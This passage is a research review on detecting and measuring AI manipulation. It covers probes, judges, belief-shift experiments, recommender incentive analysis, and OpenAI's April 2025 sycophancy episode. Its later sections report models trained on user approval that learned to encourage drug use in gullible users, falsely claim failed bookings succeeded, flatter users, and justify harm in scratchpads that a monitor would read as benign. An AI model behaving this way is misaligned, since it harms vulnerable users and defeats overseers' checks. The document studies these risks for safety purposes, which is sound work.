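The 80% is probably optimistic because the classifier had an advantage it would not have in a real product. To create brand bias, the researchers told the chatbot to describe one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and the other in one plain sentence. They then told the classifier to look for several sentences about one option and a single sentence about the other. The classifier might miss a company that promoted a hotel in some other way, perhaps by giving both hotels equal space and mentioning the noise at only one.

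### Linear probes

Judges and classifiers give an answer about a text. A linear probe reads the numbers inside a language model while it processes the text. At each word, or part of a word, the model represents what it has read so far as a long list of numbers called activations. If $h$ is that list, a probe for one tactic computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ is a list of weights, one for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. The result, $p$, is the estimated probability that the tactic is present. With only two activations, 0.8 and −0.5, weights of 2 and 1, and $b = -0.4$, the sum is $1.6 - 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.7$ and the probability is 67%. Training leaves the language model alone and fits only $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples, so it is quick and cheap.

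Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes to identify whether persuasion succeeded in a conversation, what personality the target had, and which strategy the persuader used. The probes could also locate the point in a conversation where the target was persuaded. In some settings, they identified strategies better than a prompted model did, while using less compute.

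These probes were for persuasion in the broad sense. A probe for manipulation would need labels for manipulation, which people disagree about. A successful probe also shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may not use when it writes.

Who can run a probe depends on which model it reads. Anyone with a decent computer can feed a saved conversation to an open-weight model and probe that model, but this can recover only what is in the text. Probing the chatbot that wrote the replies is more promising, because its hidden instructions affect its activations even when they don't show in its replies. This requires access to the chatbot's weights while it runs, and for most commercial products only the developer has that access. A regulator could ask the developer to run the probe, but would then have to trust the developer's labels and threshold.

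### What the words leave out

Better models and more labels would help with some of these errors, but part of the evidence is often missing from the text, and more training on text cannot supply it.

Whether "This offer ends on Friday" is helpful or manipulative depends on whether the shop renews the offer every Saturday. Under the DeepMind definitions, a promise is false if the reward is highly unlikely to materialise, and an appeal to fear exaggerates or invents a danger, so a judge needs to know how likely the reward is and how great the danger is. The definition of false urgency covers pressing someone to act by emphasising a limited timeframe, but it doesn't require the deadline to be false, so a judge that followed it closely could flag a genuine deadline.

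Researchers could give the judge the relevant facts, such as the shop's past offers or the medical risk. This should help the judge check claims about prices and deadlines. It will not reveal the speaker's aim, which several of the philosophical tests depend on and which anyone looking for a hidden objective needs to know.

Without such facts, a detector must rely on tone, and its explanations can seem stronger than they are. Gao and colleagues give their classifier's reasoning about a speech from an X-Men script, in which one mutant tells another that they must protect themselves and that their kind is the future. Annotators had labelled the speech manipulative, and the classifier gave it the same label, citing the emotional appeal, the framing as a noble cause, and the assumption that the listener understands. Most of these reasons would apply equally well to a sincere speech by a civil-rights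 leader.

Tactics can also build up over a conversation, as when a chatbot praises a user's judgement for several replies and then tells her that someone so shrewd won't need a second opinion. The praise looks harmless until the last reply. The training data are poorly suited to detecting such tactics because the dialogues are short, averaging between six and seven utterances in MentalManip and only about four turns and 80 words in ReaMent.

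AI Watchdog's coders had the same difficulty with "sneaking", which means slipping in a topic the user never raised. They saw each reply with only the user's previous message, so they couldn't check what the user had said earlier. One coder confirmed five of the eight planned cases, the lowest rate for any category. A detector that reads the whole conversation would avoid that problem, but it would also have more innocent text that it could wrongly flag.

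Omissions are even harder to detect. An honest agent could have written every sentence that the letting company's chatbot writes. A detector can flag the missing heating costs only if it has the company's own data on the flat and a list of what a tenant ought to be told. A regulator could write that list for rented flats, but nobody can write one in advance for someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job.

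Shen and colleagues found that the scores of earlier detection methods did not track how far people's beliefs moved. Omissions may be one reason, since a chatbot can change someone's beliefs by leaving out a key fact, without using any tactic.

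## Measuring whether people's beliefs and decisions were moved

A saved conversation shows what a chatbot wrote, but not whether it changed the reader's mind. To find out, researchers ask people what they think, let them talk to a chatbot, and ask again.

### How an experiment isolates an effect

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. Each participant rates a statement or an option, often on a scale from 0 to 100.
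2. The researchers assign participants at random to a chatbot with a hidden objective or to a control group.
3. Participants talk to the chatbot for a minimum number of turns, while the control group talks to a neutral chatbot or reads something.
4. Everyone gives the rating again.
5. In some studies, participants then make a choice that can cost them money.

People who choose a pushy investment chatbot for themselves might already be keener on investing. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance before the conversations, so the difference between their average belief shifts is an estimate of the chatbot's effect.

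The standard error of this difference is about $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual shifts and $n$ is the number of people in each group. If $\sigma$ is 22 points, which is realistic, a study with 500 people per group can distinguish an effect of about 3 points from chance. With 40 people per group, the effect would have to be about 10 points.

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often report an odds ratio. Suppose 20% of the control group and 50% of the chatbot group choose a risky fund. The odds are 0.25 and 1, so the odds ratio is 4, even though the share choosing the fund is only 2.5 times as large in the chatbot group.

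Participants lose nothing by changing a rating, and some may do so just to please the researchers. A choice with money at stake is better evidence, because participants would have to give up money to please the researchers.

### A hidden objective with and without manipulative strategies

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether a chatbot with a hidden objective needs a list of psychological tricks to succeed. Each of the 233 participants worked through three scenarios, either about purchases or about emotional problems. In one purchase scenario, an imaginary user wants a fitness tracker within a budget and has four unbranded products to choose from. One suits the request, one resembles an online scam, one is over budget and has features the user doesn't need, and one is cheap at first but requires a subscription.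 Each emotional scenario offered one healthy way of coping and three unhealthy ones, such as self-blame.

Participants rated all four options out of 10, talked to one of three chatbots for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and received the participant's personality scores. The neutral one had instructions to serve the user's interests. The second had a hidden objective that promised it 100 points if the user picked one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and none for the best option. The third had the same objective and a list of established manipulation strategies.

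The December 2025 version of the paper reports how often people rated the targeted harmful option above the best one. In the purchase scenarios, the odds of this were 5.24 times as high with the hidden-objective chatbot as with the neutral one, and 7.96 times as high when the chatbot also had the strategies. In the emotional scenarios, the corresponding odds ratios were 5.52 and 5.71. Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that the strategies added to the effect, and they describe their findings as preliminary.

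An earlier version of the paper gives rates for a different outcome, a shift in the person's preferred choice towards a harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, harmful shifts occurred in 42.3% of cases with the hidden objective, 41.5% with the added strategies and 12.8% with the neutral chatbot. For purchases, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative chatbot. The rate with the neutral chatbot is 35.8% in the abstract but 28.3% in the results. Either figure means that many people moved to a harmful option without being steered there, partly because the researchers also counted switches from one harmful option to another. Without a control group, the researchers would have attributed all of these shifts to the chatbot.

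The study found no added effect of the strategies, but it could have missed a noticeable one in either direction. Splitting 233 people among six combinations of chatbot and topic leaves about 39 people, or 117 decisions, in each. Even if every decision were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two such groups would be about plus or minus 13 percentage points.

Even the chatbot without the list of tactics was instructed to reason about the user's beliefs and emotions and to consider the vulnerabilities that went with the user's personality before choosing a strategy. The experiment therefore shows that a model can do without such a list, but it is less clear that a model given only a sales target would do as well.

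When the chatbot did have the list, it mostly chose pleasant strategies. It used "pleasure induction" in 29.8% of its replies about purchases and 45.8% of those about emotional problems. Guilt trips made up at most 5.1% of replies, and urgency 3.0%. A detector designed mainly to find guilt trips and urgency would have missed most of what this chatbot did.

Few participants noticed that either chatbot was manipulating them. In open comments on the purchase scenarios, 13.2% of those who talked to the chatbot with only the hidden objective mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose chatbot also had the strategies. This suggests that the extra tactics made the manipulation easier to notice. Most people in both groups still called their chatbot helpful.

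The researchers also looked for traits that made people susceptible. Low self-esteem was associated with harmful shifts in purchases (p = 0.03), but several of the other links they discuss, such as those with unemployment and trust in AI, have p-values between 0.06 and 0.09. They tested many traits, so a few links this strong could easily appear by chance.

### Detector scores and belief shifts in PUPPET

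PUPPET, a dataset from Shen and colleagues, contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, who chose a question to discuss on a topic such as money, health or loneliness. The researchers varied whether the chatbot received a profile of the participant and whether it had a hidden objective. Some hidden objectives were harmful and others were meant to benefit people, while two control conditions had none.

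Participants moved their rating by 15.7 points on average, counting moves in either direction. This average includes the control groups, people who moved away from the chatbot's position, and random variation, so it doesn't measure the size of the manipulation effect. Someone who rates the same statement twice on a 100-point slider will rarely choose the same number. If those random differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average absolute shift will be about 8 points even if nobody has changed their mind.

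The average net movement was much smaller. The paper's standardised effect of 0.148 and standard deviation of 22.4 imply a net shift of about 3 points, partly because chatbots with harmful objectives and those with beneficial ones pushed people in different directions. The odds ratio of 2.01 is a better measure of the steering. It means that the harmful objectives roughly doubled the odds of a shift towards the harmful belief.

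Shen and colleagues applied prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and persuasion to all 1,035 conversations, with GPT-4o as the judge, and compared the scores with the absolute size of each person's belief shift. The correlation was −0.022 for the prompt based on MentalManip, the film-dialogue dataset, 0.039 for a prompt that detects courtroom manipulation, and 0.007 for one that detects deception. Only PersuSafety's 1-to-5 rating of how persuasive the conversation was had a statistically significant correlation, at 0.137. Ranking by that score accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ranking by belief shift.

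The sample was large enough to make the near-zero results informative. With 1,035 conversations, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.06, so the film-dialogue prompt's true correlation with belief shift is unlikely to be much above 0.04. Shen and colleagues fairly point out that the prompts may still recognise manipulative language, as their designers intended.

Using belief change as the outcome puts the detectors at a disadvantage, though. A perfect detector of manipulation would give a low score to an honest chatbot that changed someone's mind by 30 points with good evidence, and a high score to a manipulative one that had no effect. A detector can therefore do well on this test only if manipulation reliably changes people's minds more than honest advice does.

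### Predicting how far someone will move

If detectors of tactics can't estimate the effect on a person, a language model might do so directly. Shen and colleagues gave four models each participant's conversation, the statement and the initial rating, asked the models to predict the final rating, and compared the predicted shifts with the real ones.

| Prediction | Correlation with the real shift | Average error, in points |
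|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.436 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.384 | 15.6 |
| Assume that no rating changes | none | 15.7 |

The last row comes from the average absolute shift, because a prediction of no change is wrong by exactly the amount each person moved. Only GPT-4o clearly did better than predicting no change. The others' predictions were somewhat accurate about who would move and in which direction, but poor about how far. Doubling every prediction would change the average error but leave the correlation the same.

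These correlations are not directly comparable with the detectors' scores, though they look far better. The models were predicting movement up or down, while the researchers compared the detectors mainly with the absolute size of the shift. The models were also given the initial rating, which alone contains some information about the likely shift, because someone who begins at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95. A fair test of what the conversation adds would compare each model with a simple formula that used only the initial rating, but the paper's main results do not include that comparison.

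Adding the person's demographics and personality scores noticeably helped only DeepSeek-V3.1, raising its correlation from 0.384 to 0.424. Newer models may predict better. A company could use a good predictor to stop a chatbot from sending replies likely to move people too far, or to pick the replies likely to move them furthest.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

The largest of these projects measured decisions as well as beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. One prompt told the model to use manipulative tactics to pursue a covert goal, another gave it only the goal, and the control group read one-sided information cards.

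The researchers counted two kinds of change in belief. Someone who began on the opposite side of 50 from the chatbot's goal could "flip", for example by moving from 40 to 60 when the chatbot argued in favour. Someone who began at 50 or already on the chatbot's side could only have the belief "strengthened". This separates people who changed sides from people who became surer of what they already thought, but a move from 10 to 49 would not count as a flip.

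Each subject also had a task with money at stake:

- In the policy studies, participants could donate part of a bonus, $3 in the United States, to a campaign group that shared their final view.
- In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then keep a real bonus of $1 or stake it on their chosen mix, with the possibility that it would double or halve.
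- In the health studies, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement.

The researchers invented all the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and explained this afterwards. Each topic also included a commitment that involved no money, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser.

The table lists the statistically significant differences. "Both prompts" means the prompt with tactics and the prompt with only a covert goal.

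| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Both prompts beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the prompt with tactics did best | The covert goal alone did worse than the cards |
| Belief flipped | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | The prompt with tactics beat the covert goal and the cards |
| Commitment without money | Both beat the cards | No difference | No difference |
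| Commitment with money | No difference | Both beat the cards | No difference |

The policy studies give the clearest comparison of propensity with efficacy. The model used tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal, yet none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two prompts. If the participants divided evenly, about 1,100 people faced each prompt in each subject, and perhaps half of those could flip, so the studies could easily have missed a gap of less than about 5 percentage points in the share who flipped. But the more than threefold increase in tactics evidently did not produce anything close to a threefold increase in effect.

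Tactics may sometimes matter, since the prompt with tactics did better on one outcome in finance and one in health, where the team did not measure propensity.

Akbulut and colleagues also compared policy conversations with and without a given tactic. People moved less towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt. Their beliefs changed more when it maligned an out-group or made them doubt those around them. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. They also don't establish causation, because the researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the individual tactics. A model may well use guilt because the user is already resisting, in which case guilt would appear ineffective even if it helped a little.

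The weak results in health may be partly due to the control group. Its information cards took the form of reviews from focus groups, which moved people more than the analysts' views in the finance studies or the search summaries in the policy studies. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, and the researchers suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The health results are therefore not good evidence that people are hard to influence about their health.

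Outcomes also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 were significant, while most comparisons between Britain and the United States were not. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves and their money in the health and policy studies, though their beliefs strengthened less often. Americans were more likely than Britons to donate to a policy campaign.

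Akbulut and colleagues reasonably conclude that a result from one country may not hold in another. But these tests pooled the experimental conditions, so they compare how often people donated or changed their ratings, not how much the chatbot added. If Indians had donated more often in every group, including the one that only read cards, the countries would differ even if the chatbot had the same effect in each. Comparing effects would require subtracting the rate in each country's control group.

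### Facts, accuracy and fair influence

If manipulative tactics explain so little of the difference in effect, something else in the replies must be moving people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied this for politics. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it found that the factual richness of a model's replies mattered more than the model's size or tailoring replies to the person. Akbulut and colleagues also describe experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which chatbots persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

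The evidence on tailored messages is mixed. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones, while Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects. The two teams defined personalisation differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Factual claims persuade people better than tricks do, but the number of claims in a reply doesn't show how many are true, and a participant in the middle of a chat has little chance to check. A model rewarded for persuading people could learn to fill its replies with claims, accurate or not. Researchers therefore need to check the claims separately and look for relevant facts that the model left out, because the letting company's chatbot could be manipulative even if all its claims were accurate.

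A measured effect does not prove manipulation. In the finance studies, the chatbot influenced what people did with their money, but Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have staked their bonus more often because a conversation helped them understand the funds better than cards did. Staking the dollar was not obviously a mistake either, since it would return $1.17 on average if doubling, no change and halving were equally likely.

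The study by Sabour and colleagues comes closer to showing harm because each scenario had an option that suited the imaginary user best. But this makes the choice artificial, because outside a laboratory nobody can look up the best career or the right view of a farm subsidy.

Another approach is to compare the shifts in people's opinions with those that follow careful discussion. *DeliberationBench*, by Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, does this for political topics using deliberative polls, in which people learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their opinion. According to Shen and colleagues, language models shifted opinions in broadly the same direction as the polls did. This comparison resembles Tarsney's test of what people would endorse if they were better informed. But it applies to groups, and a model could move a group in the right direction while misleading many of the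 people in it.

A more direct experiment would vary facts and tactics independently by assigning each participant to a chatbot that used both, only facts, only tactics, or neither. Researchers could then estimate how much each contributed, and whether the tactics made people less careful about weak evidence.

### Stakes, participants and duration

All three projects kept the possible losses small for ethical reasons. Participants in Akbulut and colleagues' American studies risked at most a few dollars. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary purchases and excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, and Shen and colleagues avoided extreme situations. These precautions left out some of the people and decisions that matter most, so the effects could be larger for someone like a lonely person who consults the same chatbot every night.

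Other features may have made people easier to steer than they would be at home. Participants had to keep talking for at least five or ten turns, whereas an ordinary user could stop at any time. In the policy studies they were not allowed to leave the browser window, because a quick search would have exposed the invented campaign groups. Many of the options were fictional, so participants could not draw on their own experience or a friend's. Most participants were paid by the task, which gave them a reason to go along with whatever was on the screen. It is hard to say whether these biases outweigh the ones in the other direction.

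The three projects also measured the effect immediately after the conversation. A person who rates a risky investment 10 points higher at the end of a chat may return to her old view within hours, or may buy the investment the next morning. Even a belief that lasts an hour may do damage if she acts on it, because some of these decisions can't be undone.

Asif and colleagues followed up their 120 participants after 24 hours and after one week. They report that the effects faded but did not disappear, and that they lasted longest when the chatbot had appealed to authority. After a week, their index of persistence was 0.61 for that condition and 0.32 for neutral replies. The neutral figure is puzzling, because there should have been little manipulation to persist. The index is also hard to interpret, because it comes from a model borrowed from the study of epidemics and the paper's main results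 don't include the ratings themselves at each date.

Better evidence that a chatbot can have a lasting effect comes from a study where most people would welcome the effect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a language model talk to people about conspiracy theories they believed. Shen and colleagues cite it as showing that beliefs can stay changed after the conversation ends. But a change of mind made for good reasons may last longer than one made under a false deadline, so we can't infer from this result how long the effects of manipulation last.

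## Finding and removing the incentive to manipulate in training

To measure how much a chatbot influences people, an experiment has to expose them to that influence. A developer can look for problems earlier by checking whether training rewards a system for changing its users.

### A causal diagram of a recommender

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to look for an incentive to manipulate. In its diagram of a recommender, the system chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, because people click on what interests them, and a second path runs through the user's opinions.

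An invented example shows when that path matters. A service picks one video a day for a viewer and earns a point for each click over two days. At first, she clicks on a documentary 60% of the time and on an outrage clip 40%. If the first day's video is an outrage clip, her taste changes, and the next day she would click on another outrage clip 90% of the time and on a documentary only 20%.

| Videos on the two days | Expected clicks | Expected clicks had her taste stayed the same |
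|---|---|---|
| Documentary, documentary | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Documentary, outrage | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Outrage, documentary | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Outrage, outrage | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Two outrage clips earn the most. If her taste had stayed as the documentaries would have left it, the same clips would have earned only 0.8, so the service gains from the change in her taste.

Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. Let $U$ be the reward, $X$ the viewer's preferences, and $X_d$ the preferences she would have if the system showed her $d$. The system has the incentive if, for every policy that earns the most reward,

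$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

where $U_{X_d}$ is the reward when the system acts as before but her preferences are $X_d$. (A policy is the rule by which a system picks its actions.) The definition also covers an incentive to keep preferences as they are.

The researchers prove that looking for a path is an exact test. If no path of arrows runs from the system's decision through $X$ to its reward, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. If there is a path, the diagram does not show how strong the incentive is. A developer who forgets an arrow may also miss the incentive.

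They also suggest training a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, so that changing the user's tastes doesn't increase the reward. The model should learn from posts shown individually, because clicks from the middle of a long feed already reflect the effects of earlier posts. It will also go out of date, so a user who takes up gardening for her own reasons would have to wait for someone to retrain it before the rewards reflected her new interest.

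### Predicting and penalising shifts in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, make room for preferences that change anyway. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network as a learner model on records of what users saw and chose. It estimates each user's current preferences, and an assumed rule turns these into predicted choices.
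2. Simulate a candidate policy. The network predicts the user's next choice, adds it to her history and repeats, which gives a forecast of her preferences under a recommender that nobody has launched yet.
3. Compare this forecast with a baseline.
4. Train the recommender on the simulated users, with a penalty for moving them away from the baseline.

They think the ideal baseline would be how someone's preferences would develop if she could see all available content and had full control over how she changed. Since nobody can observe that, they use two substitutes: her initial preferences, and the preferences she would develop if a recommender picked content at random.

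They represent preferences as a list of numbers $u_t$ and an item as a list $x_t$, so that the person's engagement with the item is the product $x_t^\top u_t$. The distance from a baseline is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

This is the engagement the policy gets from the person as she has become, minus what the same items would have got from the person she would have been. Subtracting a share of each distance from engagement and rescaling gives the training objective:

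$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t + \nu_1\, x_t^\top u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

Here $u_0$ is her initial preferences, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ is her preferences under random content, and the weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalty. Both weights were 1 in the experiments.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They compared recommenders that maximised long-term engagement with short-sighted ones that pursued only immediate engagement:

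| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, judged by initial preferences | Same items, judged by preferences under random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender pushed users' preferences towards one small region, where users were easier to predict. The short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree, so rewarding only the next click reduces the problem but does not solve it.

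The penalised long-term recommender did much better on the last two measures, but some improvement was almost guaranteed because those measures were part of its training objective. The loss of engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call it slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that would matter to most companies. Compared with the short-sighted recommender, the loss is only about 8%.

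These figures come from training on the true simulated users. When the researchers trained and evaluated with the learned network instead, the penalised recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the network estimated the total score of the unpenalised recommender, the more harmful of the two, at 7.17, about twice the true total of 3.36. The simulation was also designed so that a long-term recommender would gain from changing people. Real users are harder to model than simulated ones and may also be harder to change.

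A penalty also leaves some of the incentive in place. In the two-day example, suppose the service adds to its score the clicks its videos would get from her original taste, with a weight of 1. Two outrage clips then score 1.3 + 0.8 = 2.1, against 2.4 for two documentaries. But each further day adds 1.3 for outrage and only 1.2 for documentaries, so changing her taste gives the higher score over six days or more. A weight of 2 would prevent this in the example, but a developer wouldn't know the right weight for real users.

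### Leaving changed preferences out of the reward

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) aims to remove the incentive entirely. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately changing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. The developer then rewards the system only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

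If $Z$ stands for the viewer's preferences and $\bar a$ for a default action, the system picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\right]$$

This is the reward that $a$ would earn if her preferences developed as they would have under the default. In the two-day example, with the documentary as the default, the last column of the table shows this reward. Two documentaries have the highest reward in that column, at 1.2, and adding more days doesn't change that.

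In a toy example, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round for 1 point, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path. A recommender with the same kind of objective could adapt to a viewer's new interest in gardening but would get no reward for creating it.

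Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated service with ten types of user and ten types of article. It slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, and increased training time by less than 15%. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even a random recommender caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more by repeatedly showing users the same topic.

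The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. The researchers suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, since they already withstand influence from many sides, but acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise someone will still do so if the most interesting articles for a person with her outlook also radicalise her.

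The calculation is also difficult, because beyond a single step no experiment can measure the quantity the system is supposed to maximise. Such an experiment would have to show a viewer outrage clips while her preferences developed as if she had watched documentaries. Developers therefore need a simulation or strong assumptions, as well as some way to observe beliefs. They also give up some good influence, since a reading app trained this way would receive no reward for helping a reader acquire a taste for harder books.

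### Language models trained on users' approval

A chatbot doesn't need weeks of viewing history to change the person who rates it. A reply can alter her mood or beliefs before she presses the thumbs-up button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to write more of the replies that got a thumbs up and fewer of those that got a thumbs down. Other language models played the users, in four settings:

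- Users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent, and approved when it supported them. It learned to encourage them and even to advise them on how to do it.
- Users asked for a booking, and the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The model learned to claim success, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave later replies higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
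- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

The original model had safety training and behaved well almost everywhere, yet these habits appeared within a few rounds. They also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest (27 billion parameters). The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so rewarding short-term results would not have prevented the problem.

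Most people would disapprove of a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to identify these users from their descriptions and encourage them to take drugs, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This earned more approval than treating all users well or encouraging them all would have.

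This kind of targeting is hard to see in averages. If 2% of users are gameable and the model treats all of them badly but nobody else, its overall rate of harmful replies rises by only two percentage points, and a random sample of 100 conversations will include none of those users about 13% of the time. On standard tests of flattery and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model, presumably because the tests lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

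The descriptions made targeting easier than it might be in practice, because they implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the model also learned to target users without this hint. They admit that the feedback in the smoking setting is unrealistic, but point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on the judgements of real people led models to mislead those people about facts and code. That study supports the general mechanism, though misleading people in this way is much milder than encouraging drug use.

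#### What the remedies did

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model was getting safer.

They then had GPT-4o-mini screen conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and one that turned rejected replies into examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the incentive to manipulate remained, and the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder to recognise as manipulation.

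Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't necessarily have exposed this. When the researchers let a model trained in the therapy setting think in a hidden scratchpad, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A monitor searching for malicious plans would mostly have found concern for the user. Such text may not reflect how the model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of either good or bad intent.

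### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A milder form of the problem reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

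That was an early assessment, and OpenAI described no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, which included fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past chats. Still, the explanation fits what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation the year before. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, as saying that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

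OpenAI's checks before launch failed. Its automated tests of behaviour looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, so the company launched it. The measures in such trials include thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback used in training, so a model that has learned to win approval will do well on them.

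OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good. The episode is good evidence that flattery can get through a large company's checks. OpenAI did not report whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, so the episode does not provide evidence of the targeting seen in the simulations.

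### Newer training with user feedback

Companies have continued to train on signals from users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions Meta deployed between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long trials, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

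Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team also trained models to predict users' reactions but found the data noisy. It used two of these predictions only to select training examples: whether a user would give a thumbs up and whether the user would continue the chat within ten minutes. The team called the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

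This makes the link between users' reactions and the model's reward less direct than a thumbs-up signal would, but doesn't remove it. A user's mood or loneliness still affects whether she continues the conversation, and the company still picks models by engagement. A character could raise engagement by being better company or by making people feel guilty about leaving, and a week-long engagement trial can't distinguish between these causes.

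A developer can also test the reward before training a model on it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines five reward models, programs that score a language model's replies during training. The researchers kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a user's suggestion and checked whether the scores shifted towards it. All five models showed significant sycophancy, though the four newer ones showed much less than the oldest. Such tests are cheap and put nobody at risk. But they cover only agreement with a user's suggestion on questions with a known answer, so a reward model that passed might still favour a reply that talked someone out of a booking.

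### Which changes are legitimate

Every method that penalises or ignores changes in preferences needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines which changes count as harm. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the difficulty of choosing one with the example of Bob, who doesn't want his recommender to show him conspiracy theories. If it showed him some anyway, he would come to believe them and want more.

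Suppose the system's reward is Bob's satisfaction at each moment. The first conspiracy video reduces the total reward by 100 points, but each later one adds 100, so converting him increases the total if the interaction lasts more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on long-term clicks optimize roughly this objective.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him, but under the same rule someone who started out believing conspiracy theories would keep getting them indefinitely. The researchers describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's initial preferences and keeps encouraging his unhealthy thoughts, even though he would have come to question them.

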